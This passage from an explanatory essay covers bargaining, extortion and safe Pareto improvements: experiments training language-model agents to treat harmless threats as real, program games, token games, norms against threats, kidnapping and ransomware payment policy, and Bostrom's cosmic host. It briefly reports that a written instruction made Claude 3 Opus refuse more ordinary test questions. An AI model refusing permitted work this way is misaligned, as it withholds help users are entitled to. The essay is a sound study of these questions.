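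The researchers also tested for side effects using 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A good method would leave the model's behaviour unchanged in these situations.

| Method | Average change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Written instruction, with reasoning before the answer | Slightly over 5 points |
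| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Written instruction, without reasoning | Over 10 points |

The three-step method and fine-tuning barely affected scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The written instruction made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

These models are now old, and newer ones might follow the written instruction better. More importantly, nobody played the threatener, so the experiments tested whether a target can treat harmless threats as real ones, but not whether a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless threat. The agents could also only give in or refuse. A real business might fight damaging rumours with its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues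 suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each type of threat.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Safe Pareto improvements can also help when both sides make demands. The 2022 theory assumed that players who send representatives to bargain for them can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who can, and who choose whatever gives them the best result on average. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting.

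In one example, two people's assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing. Each person might expect the other to yield and so submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot.

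The remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what would happen if both sides made their usual demands. If those demands clash and the other program is willing to accept the same improvement, such as the third slot, both take it. Otherwise, each makes its usual demand. A player who is confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate has no reason to refuse, because renegotiation changes the outcome only when both sides gain.

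The two sides still have to choose among possible improvements, a problem Oesterheld and Conitzer called the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's code. They call an outcome efficient if it can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Under further assumptions about not being punished, they prove that players will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough for each to get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 point each. This guarantees a player little if some efficient outcome leaves that player with almost nothing.

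The proof also assumes that each player's expectations about the other are fixed, but a safety net might change them. Suppose that whenever Ada and Ben both demand 20 points from the joint project, their programs settle on 10 each. Demanding 20 is now never worse than staying flexible, and it is better whenever the other player is flexible. If both therefore demand 20 every time, each always gets 10, which is less than the average of 13.3 they got when a clash meant losing the project. Settling on 15 each would avoid the problem, but they would have to agree in advance on an even split.

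### Keeping the incentives the same

One way to avoid making players bolder is to improve every outcome without changing their relative attractiveness. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) does this with token games. Players first promise to take particular real actions depending on everyone's token moves. They then make those moves, which mean nothing in themselves, such as writing a word on paper.

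In the main example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by announcement. If both expect to get nearly 5 points by sending their navies while the other side backs down, no single deal can satisfy both, because the highest total is 7. In the token game, each country secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and the two then carry out an agreed lottery over real actions. Some lotteries include claims to the whole passage, which neither country would normally make but which produce a larger total.

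| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (The paper's lottery for the last row gives −5.5, which doesn't fit this rule, but an even chance of war or joint control gives −4.) Choosing the navy is therefore exactly as tempting as before, and players who care only about payoffs should make the same choices. Neither country does worse, whichever row they reach. The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, which is more plausible for players who calculate carefully than for governments that have to please voters.

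Observers can check whether the countries kept their promises, but a surrogate goal is much harder to check because Ada has to know how Ben, or a representative acting for him, will make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that nobody can have this much insight into decisions people make in their own minds. They also study players who can credibly reveal what they would have done and then promise to act on it. If everyone can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game could have ended wastefully.

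### How often do such improvements exist?

Token games need a way to improve the outcomes, which many games don't offer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore let players promise to pay each other, to destroy some of their own payoff, or to trade with an outsider. They tested the options that don't need an outsider on 350,000 random two-player games in which each player had three to nine actions.

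| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| New goals for their representatives, as in the 2022 theory | 6.4% |
| New goals for their representatives, with payments | 12.1% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with destruction of payoffs | 10.6% |
| A token game, with payments | 46.3% |

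Payments make by far the biggest difference, but in about seven in ten of the games that a token game with payments could improve, only one player could gain. Random games are also a poor guide to how often threats can be made harmless, because nobody chose their payoffs to resemble extortion. For example, payments can't help Ada and Ben with the joint project, because three of its four outcomes already use all 30 points, and any payment that increased one player's share would reduce the other's.

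Before making their demands, Ada and Ben could sell an outsider, Dan, a contract in which they promise to complete the project whatever they demand, and to give him all 30 points if their demands clash. A clash is still as bad for them as before, so neither has a new reason to demand more. If each demands 20 points a third of the time, they clash one time in nine, so the contract is worth about 3.3 points to Dan. If he pays that much and they share it equally, each averages 15 points instead of 13.3.

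The contract can also replace suffering. In the version where Ada backs her demand with a threat, a clash leaves each of them 10 points down. Without anyone creating suffering, they could instead promise Dan 50 points after a clash, 30 from the project and 10 from each of them. They would clash one time in 25, so the contract would be worth 2 points, and each would again average 15.

Dan takes an ordinary gamble. Because he would profit from a clash, he must have no way to cause one. Ada and Ben must also learn nothing about each other from the price he pays, which they can ensure by keeping it secret until they have played. Under these conditions, an outsider makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game where the players could end up wasting something.

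More powerful commitments bring back some of the original bargaining problem. When the players can only give their representatives new goals, few games have any safe improvements, but when a game does, both players nearly always prefer the same one. With token games and payments, they prefer different improvements in about 8 per cent of all games. If they can't agree on one, they have to play the original game.

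## How could social norms favour promises over threats?

If Ada can't tell targets apart, her decision depends mostly on what targets usually do and hardly at all on Ben's own policy. When she threatens 10 units of suffering and demands 5 units of resources, she gains on average only if more than two-thirds of targets give in. If fewer do, she does better to threaten nobody, which also protects the targets who would have given in.

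A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone doesn't. A norm against threats can encourage targets to refuse, and it can also lead third parties to penalise threateners, for example by no longer trading with them. If these penalties take another *r* units from Ada whenever she makes a threat, whether or not the target complies, the threat is worthwhile only if compliance exceeds (10 + *r*)/15.

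| Penalty for making a threat | Compliance needed for threats to pay | Refusals needed to stop threats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 67% | More than 33% |
| 2 | Above 80% | More than 20% |
| 4 | Above 93% | More than 7% |
| 5 | Threats never pay | None |

At a penalty of 5, Ada can at best break even, and only if every target pays. A penalty as large as the demand makes a threat unprofitable even if every target gives in. Such a penalty matters most for people who care intensely about suffering. When Ada threatened 2 units of suffering to get 9 units of resources from someone with *w* = 5, she needed only 18 per cent of such targets to pay. To stop her, more than 82 per cent would have to refuse, or others would have to impose a penalty of 9.

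None of this reduces what she can earn from a promise. If she is the better producer and sells Ben 15 units of happiness for 12 units of resources, she still makes a profit of 2. The same network of trading partners can also make her promise more believable. If she took Ben's payment and delivered nothing, she would save 10 units, but if others then stopped buying from her, she would lose the profit of 2 units on every later sale. She would keep her word if she expected to lose more than five sales.

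### Who pays for the norm?

If 100 targets like Ben, all with *w* = 1, face the same threat and all pay, they give up 500 units that they would have turned into happiness. Each refusal adds 5 points to the loss, because 10 units of suffering replace a payment of 5. The loss reaches 665 points with 33 refusals, but with 34, Ada has no reason to threaten anyone and the loss drops to zero.

These targets all care about the same total, so none of them wants to leave refusal to others. But none should want to refuse unless they expect at least 34 refusals in total. A society in which everyone gives in can therefore persist even though all its members would prefer one in which a third refuse. People who care mainly about themselves also face the free-rider problem of public goods, because a refuser suffers the harm while everyone else enjoys the protection.

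Buyers also lose by penalising Ada. At a price of 12, Ben gained 3 points from buying happiness from her and she gained 2, so a buyer who cancels one purchase to punish her loses more than she does. Each buyer would therefore prefer that someone else punish her. The norm might then have to require penalties for people who keep trading with threateners, and perhaps for people who fail to penalise those traders.

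Threats can also be kept secret, whereas the table assumes that others always learn of them. If others learn of a threat only when the target refuses and Ada creates the suffering, her break-even compliance is (10 + *r*)/(15 + *r*). A penalty of 2 then raises it from 67 to 71 per cent, and a penalty of 5 raises it only to 75. No finite penalty stops her from threatening someone she is certain will comply, because others never learn of that threat. The target may also keep quiet for fear of attracting more demands. So a norm against threats depends partly on victims reporting the demands they gave in to.

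### Telling threats from penalties and offers

"Stop making threats or we will stop trading with you" is a threat by the definition used here, because Ada would end up below her baseline unless she complied. A norm against all threats would therefore also prohibit the threats needed to enforce it.

The norm could make an exception for conditional harms that are meant only to stop threats. People would then have to agree on who made the first threat, and Ada might claim that Ben and his friends were extorting her. An embargo is safer than threatening suffering in return, because if it fails, the parties lose some trade but nobody suffers. It may not count as a threat if buyers avoid Ada because they expect her to extort them next, since they would avoid her even if they had no wish to change her behaviour.

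Everyone also has to use the same baseline. In the by-product case, where Ada's usual building method created 10 units of suffering, she gained 2 units when Ben paid her 4 to use the clean method. Observers who think nobody may create suffering could call this extortion and impose a penalty of 2. She would then have nothing to gain from the deal, so the suffering would continue. But if observers excuse any suffering that Ada describes as a by-product, she can start creating suffering to sell its removal.

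A custom might help if it let her ask only for the 2 units that the clean method costs her, as under the ROSE value. Her costs might also be easier to check than her motives. The custom would need some flexibility, because she gains nothing by accepting a payment that exactly covers her costs.

### What refusing kidnappers achieves

Governments have long argued over whether refusing ransom protects their citizens. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) used a statistical model to study three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. An earlier paper, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and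 Sandler, 2009), found that past concessions did more to generate new kidnappings than deaths or violent endings in earlier incidents did.

Terrorists still kidnap citizens of countries that refuse to pay ransoms. A news release from the University of Texas at Dallas, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), reports that the United States had 84 victims since 2001, more than any other country. In the release, Sandler said that terrorists kept seizing Americans and Britons for publicity, but that the American number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

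The think tank New America disputes that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping. Its report *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counted 225 Americans taken hostage since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and its number of hostages, and attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. These totals can't settle the matter, since countries differ in how many of their citizens work in dangerous places and in how much publicity a captive brings. Brandt and colleagues' approach also has a weakness, because kidnappers may win concessions at times when they control territory and can hold hostages safely, and kidnapping would be more common at those times even if nobody paid.

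Brian Jenkins, who worked on hostage policy at the research organisation RAND from the early 1970s, has doubted for decades that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. RAND's early research found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, offers several explanations. Kidnappers may not know the policy or may not believe it. They may want a ransom from some other government, or want attention, human shields or an excuse for murder. American practice has also been less strict than the policy. Families and companies have paid ransoms privately, and in the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon.

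According to Jenkins, kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their groups, and this appears to be the most important factor in reducing kidnappings. This suggests that punishing kidnappers does more to reduce kidnappings than refusing to pay ransoms, although a state that can catch kidnappers is probably also more stable in other ways. Jenkins still thinks the American government should not pay. One reason not to pay, apart from deterrence, is that ransoms fund more terrorism.

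Refusing to pay a ransom can be terrible for the hostage. According to New America, more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners kidnapped by al-Qaeda and its affiliates went free, but only two of the eight Americans among them did. Jenkins estimates in *A grim choice* that a hostage who is neither ransomed nor rescued has a more than 60 per cent chance of being murdered. In a rescue attempt, the hostage's chance of being killed is about 25 per cent. Even if a norm of refusal saves future hostages, it endangers present ones, who usually had no part in choosing it.

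### Why ransomware survives so many refusals

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment to restore it or keep it private. Victims now refuse much more often. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that 78.9 per cent of victims paid in 2022, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware, which helps victims respond, has seen a similar trend in its own cases. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by Coveware's parent company, Veeam, reports that 36 per cent paid in the second quarter of 2024, 26 per cent a year later and 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. The share rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom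 Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) found higher rates of payment. Of victims whose data had been encrypted, 48 per cent paid, as did 72 per cent of local and state government organisations. Encryption can stop an organisation from working, so those victims are under more pressure than victims who have only had data stolen. Coveware's clients have hired professional advisers and don't represent victims in general.

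Ransomware has kept growing, although by Ada's arithmetic refusals on this scale should have ended the business. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Gangs may exaggerate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) separately counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, of which the victims had confirmed 247. But that count was also a record, and 61 per cent higher than a year earlier.

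The likely explanation is that a gang can publish stolen files for almost nothing, whereas Ada has to give up 10 units of monuments to create the suffering. Most of the gang's expense comes earlier, in breaking in, and is the same whether or not the victim pays. If a break-in takes $20,000 worth of effort and each victim who pays hands over $400,000, the median payment in Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, the gang breaks even when one victim in twenty pays.

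In its first mass theft of data in 2021, the gang Clop reportedly bought the means of breaking in for a few hundred thousand dollars and stole data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid and that Clop probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Refusing to pay does reduce criminals' income, and total ransom payments fell in both 2024 and 2025, to around $820 million. But refusals are much less likely to stop threats altogether when the threatener loses almost nothing by failing.

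Most victims who refuse to pay probably do so because they have learned that paying may not work, rather than out of solidarity with future victims. When police took over the systems of the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which someone reportedly paid for the deletion of data stolen from the software company Klue, but a second criminal group then turned up with samples of it. After the South African company MIP Holdings paid, the gang extorting it began demanding money from the company's clients.

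Ransomware gangs are therefore losing money because nobody can rely on their promises. Ada might be able to bind herself to leave Ben alone once he has paid. If so, he lacks what is probably the main reason more victims now refuse to pay.

### Making refusal compulsory

A law against giving in to threats can remove the need for targets to trust one another to refuse. On 3 December 2026, the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, argues that the ban will make hospitals, councils and schools less attractive targets. Medium and large businesses will have to report attacks and, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*, tell the authorities if they pay.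 Reporting would reduce the secrecy that protects threateners when their targets give in.

Whether the ban works depends partly on whether attackers can tell which organisations it covers. If they can, they can attack others instead. If they choose victims without checking, they will respond only to the average chance of being paid, and Britain may be too small to change that. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a 2025 workshop of 38 people, mostly senior industry figures, at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Some participants thought that most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain in particular, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total.

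A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* expected gangs to turn to organisations outside the ban. He also warned that the ban would either criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obeyed with long and expensive disruption. The government promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves, but didn't explain in its announcement how the ban would be enforced or when it would begin.

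A ban could protect altruists in the same way if it bound all of them and Ada knew it. But Ada may be outside its jurisdiction, and obeying it could be very hard. A hospital without working systems may be unable to treat some patients. Ben would have to watch suffering he could have stopped, and he may refuse to obey any law that requires this.

### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Civilisations too far apart to exchange messages can't pass laws together or fine one another. If they share any norms, each must work them out by reasoning about what the others would accept. This resembles acausal trade, but it need not involve a particular partner.

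A civilisation that wants favour from distant strangers would probably do better to make something many civilisations value than to guess what one of them wants, since one product could then earn favour from all of them. Suppose something takes 10 units to make, and a thousand civilisations would each do something in return worth 0.02 units to the maker. The total return is 20 units, whereas a single partner would have to return more than 10 units for the maker to gain. Happiness might be a good candidate if enough powerful actors care about it.

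Civilisations could also refuse to take part in some kinds of exchange. If they concluded that most others would be better off without threats, each could decide to ignore distant threats and make nothing for anyone who relies on threats. Such an embargo needs no negotiation, but everyone has to arrive independently at roughly the same rule.

Simple rules are the most likely to meet that condition. One such rule is respect for boundaries, under which nobody enters or alters what belongs to someone else without consent. Very different beings might arrive at this rule because nearly all of them want to protect something. It would forbid Ada from invading Ben's territory, but it wouldn't stop her from making suffering on her own territory with her own resources. A rule that stopped her would have to cover what people do on their own territory to influence others, which is much harder to define.

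Each civilisation also needs a reason to comply when nobody can check. Caspar Oesterheld's theory of multiverse-wide cooperation offers one. It is based on the same idea as evidential cooperation in large worlds, that we should act on a rule we would like all agents who reason as we do to follow. If an agent in Ada's position decides to threaten, she should expect that others who reason like her are deciding the same, and that some of their targets share her love of monuments.

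This gives her less reason to comply if she is unusually strong. Her choice may best predict the choices of equally strong agents, who also have little to fear. If she cares only about her own monuments and nobody can threaten them, what others do elsewhere doesn't matter to her.

Correlation between targets' decisions may not be enough to make refusing worthwhile. Suppose Ben faces a threat that Ada is already bound to carry out. At *w* = 1, refusing is 5 points worse than paying. His refusal may be evidence that many others like him refuse, which would discourage threats elsewhere and save 5 points for each threat that nobody makes. But it is also evidence that others refuse threats that have already been made, and each of those refusals loses another 5 points. Refusing is worthwhile only if the threats it prevents outnumber all the refusals, including his own. That requires threateners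 to predict targets well, which they may not do even if targets reason alike.

The correlation may also be weak. Two civilisations might reason identically about arithmetic but have different histories, values and views about whether one's choices are evidence about others' choices. Large numbers can make up for a weak correlation, since a one-in-a-million effect on a billion agents still amounts to a thousand agents. But nobody knows how strong the correlation is or how many agents there are, so any estimate depends almost entirely on guesses.

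### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers who might set such norms. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent systems, beings running our world as a simulation, or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, mainly because there are several independent ways it could exist. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

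The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do. Its members could come to share values as they develop, or coordinate by modelling each other's choices. Even members in conflict might want a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Bostrom recommends that any superintelligence we build be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates broadly, respects the host's norms and helps reduce conflict among the host's members.

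Bostrom doesn't claim that those norms would forbid threats of suffering, although he expects good citizens to avoid illegitimate means of getting their way. Cooperative beings have reason to discourage threats, which waste resources when they fail. But Bostrom suggests that the host could itself influence places beyond its reach by predicting how actors there will behave and treating things they care about in its own territory accordingly. If Ben cares about happiness everywhere, the host could reward his good conduct by making happiness or punish his misconduct by making suffering. To Ben, a norm enforced with suffering would look very much like extortion.

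Bostrom also can't know who belongs to the host, and he admits that we often don't know what its norms would require. If it consists mostly of AI systems that turned out differently from what their makers intended, their wishes might have little in common with human morality. He raises the possibility that most such systems end up with the same goal, in which case they might welcome more like themselves. Human intuitions may therefore be a poor guide to the host's norms, since they come from a single species that may be very unusual.

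Even with a complete list of members, we wouldn't know how much each one counts. Bostrom mentions equal votes for persons or for civilisations, votes in proportion to energy or computing power, and extra votes for early or powerful civilisations. He argues that we shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different. Deferring in this way has a drawback if the norms reflect power. Actors who are good at causing harm would prefer a rule that lets them benefit from it, and weighting votes by power might give them that rule.

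Enforcement has the same bias. A penalty of 2 deters Ada only if she has 2 units' worth of cooperation to lose. An embargo may barely affect a civilisation that owns most of the resources in its region, or one that has linear values and little to gain from trade. The norm would then restrain weak threateners but not the strongest ones.

### Would norm-keepers survive competition?

Joe Carlsmith asked in 2025 whether good values can survive competition, and a similar question applies to norms against threats, because maintaining them takes resources. Suppose two groups of civilisations start with equal resources, but those that police threats grow by 8 per cent a century and the others by 10 per cent. After 100 centuries, a short time by cosmic standards, the norm-keepers' share of resources falls from a half to about 14 per cent, which reduces the penalties they can impose.

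However, the expense need not last. A norm that everyone expects to hold rarely has to be enforced, and threateners who misjudge it become poorer. If Ada makes 100 threats and 40 targets refuse, she collects 300 units and spends 400 on suffering. If only five refuse, she collects 475 and spends 50. Competition therefore weakens threateners when the refusal rate is above the threshold, but lets them grow at their targets' expense when it is below, so much may depend on a society's initial refusal rate. These differences in growth matter less once actors have claimed all the resources within reach and can secure their borders.

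Competition could also make threats to create suffering rare, but in a worse way than social norms would. Nobody can use these threats to extort people who don't care about suffering. If people who do care keep losing resources to people who don't, few powerful actors will be left to threaten, but hardly anyone will pay for happiness either.

People who don't care about suffering may still support a general norm against threats, since someone could threaten to destroy their monuments. This is probably the best reason to expect wide support for the norm. But they might be satisfied with a narrower rule that protects property but not people like Ben.

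### Could a law against threats last?

A shared legal system could replace scattered refusals and embargoes with courts and police. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay that discusses threats, say it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats would be stable and acceptable to all parties. They therefore think threats could remain a problem even in a future with laws.

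Ada's position illustrates the first doubt. With *w* = 3 and even bargaining, her power to create suffering gives her 110 points instead of 100. She would therefore want about 10 units to sign a ban, the same amount the threat would have earned her. If Ben paid, he would give up as much for a law against extortion as he would have lost to extortion, though the payment might still be worthwhile if it ended all later demands.

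As with the ROSE value, they would agree more easily before either knew who would be better at causing harm. But if Ada later found that she had the advantage, she would gain 10 units by leaving the agreement. The law would last only if she would lose more than that by leaving. An enforcer strong enough to ensure this could extort everyone, while an alliance of enforcers would have to stop its own members from relying on others to do the work.

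The lawmakers might avoid arguing about baselines by banning the deliberate or careless production of suffering, whatever its purpose. They would then not need to judge motives in the by-product case, since Ada would have to use the clean method. She would want 2 units in compensation to agree, which is far less than the harm prevented. The ban would not cover threats to destroy monuments or to stop making happiness. Inspectors would also need to recognise suffering in unfamiliar kinds of matter, and people may never agree on how to do that.

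Giving lawmakers that much control is also risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that under majority rule, people might ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly. A legislature with the power to eliminate dolorium from every galaxy could also ban hedonium.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that discussing threats may encourage them, and this concern also applies to discussing norms. But a norm needs some publicity, because a policy of refusal can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. It is more dangerous to publish what each target fears most and how much they would pay to prevent it. When the gang Rhysida demanded 30 bitcoins from the state of Berlin in 2026, the government could refuse publicly without saying which stolen files worried it most. Rhysida then published about 5.8 terabytes of the files.
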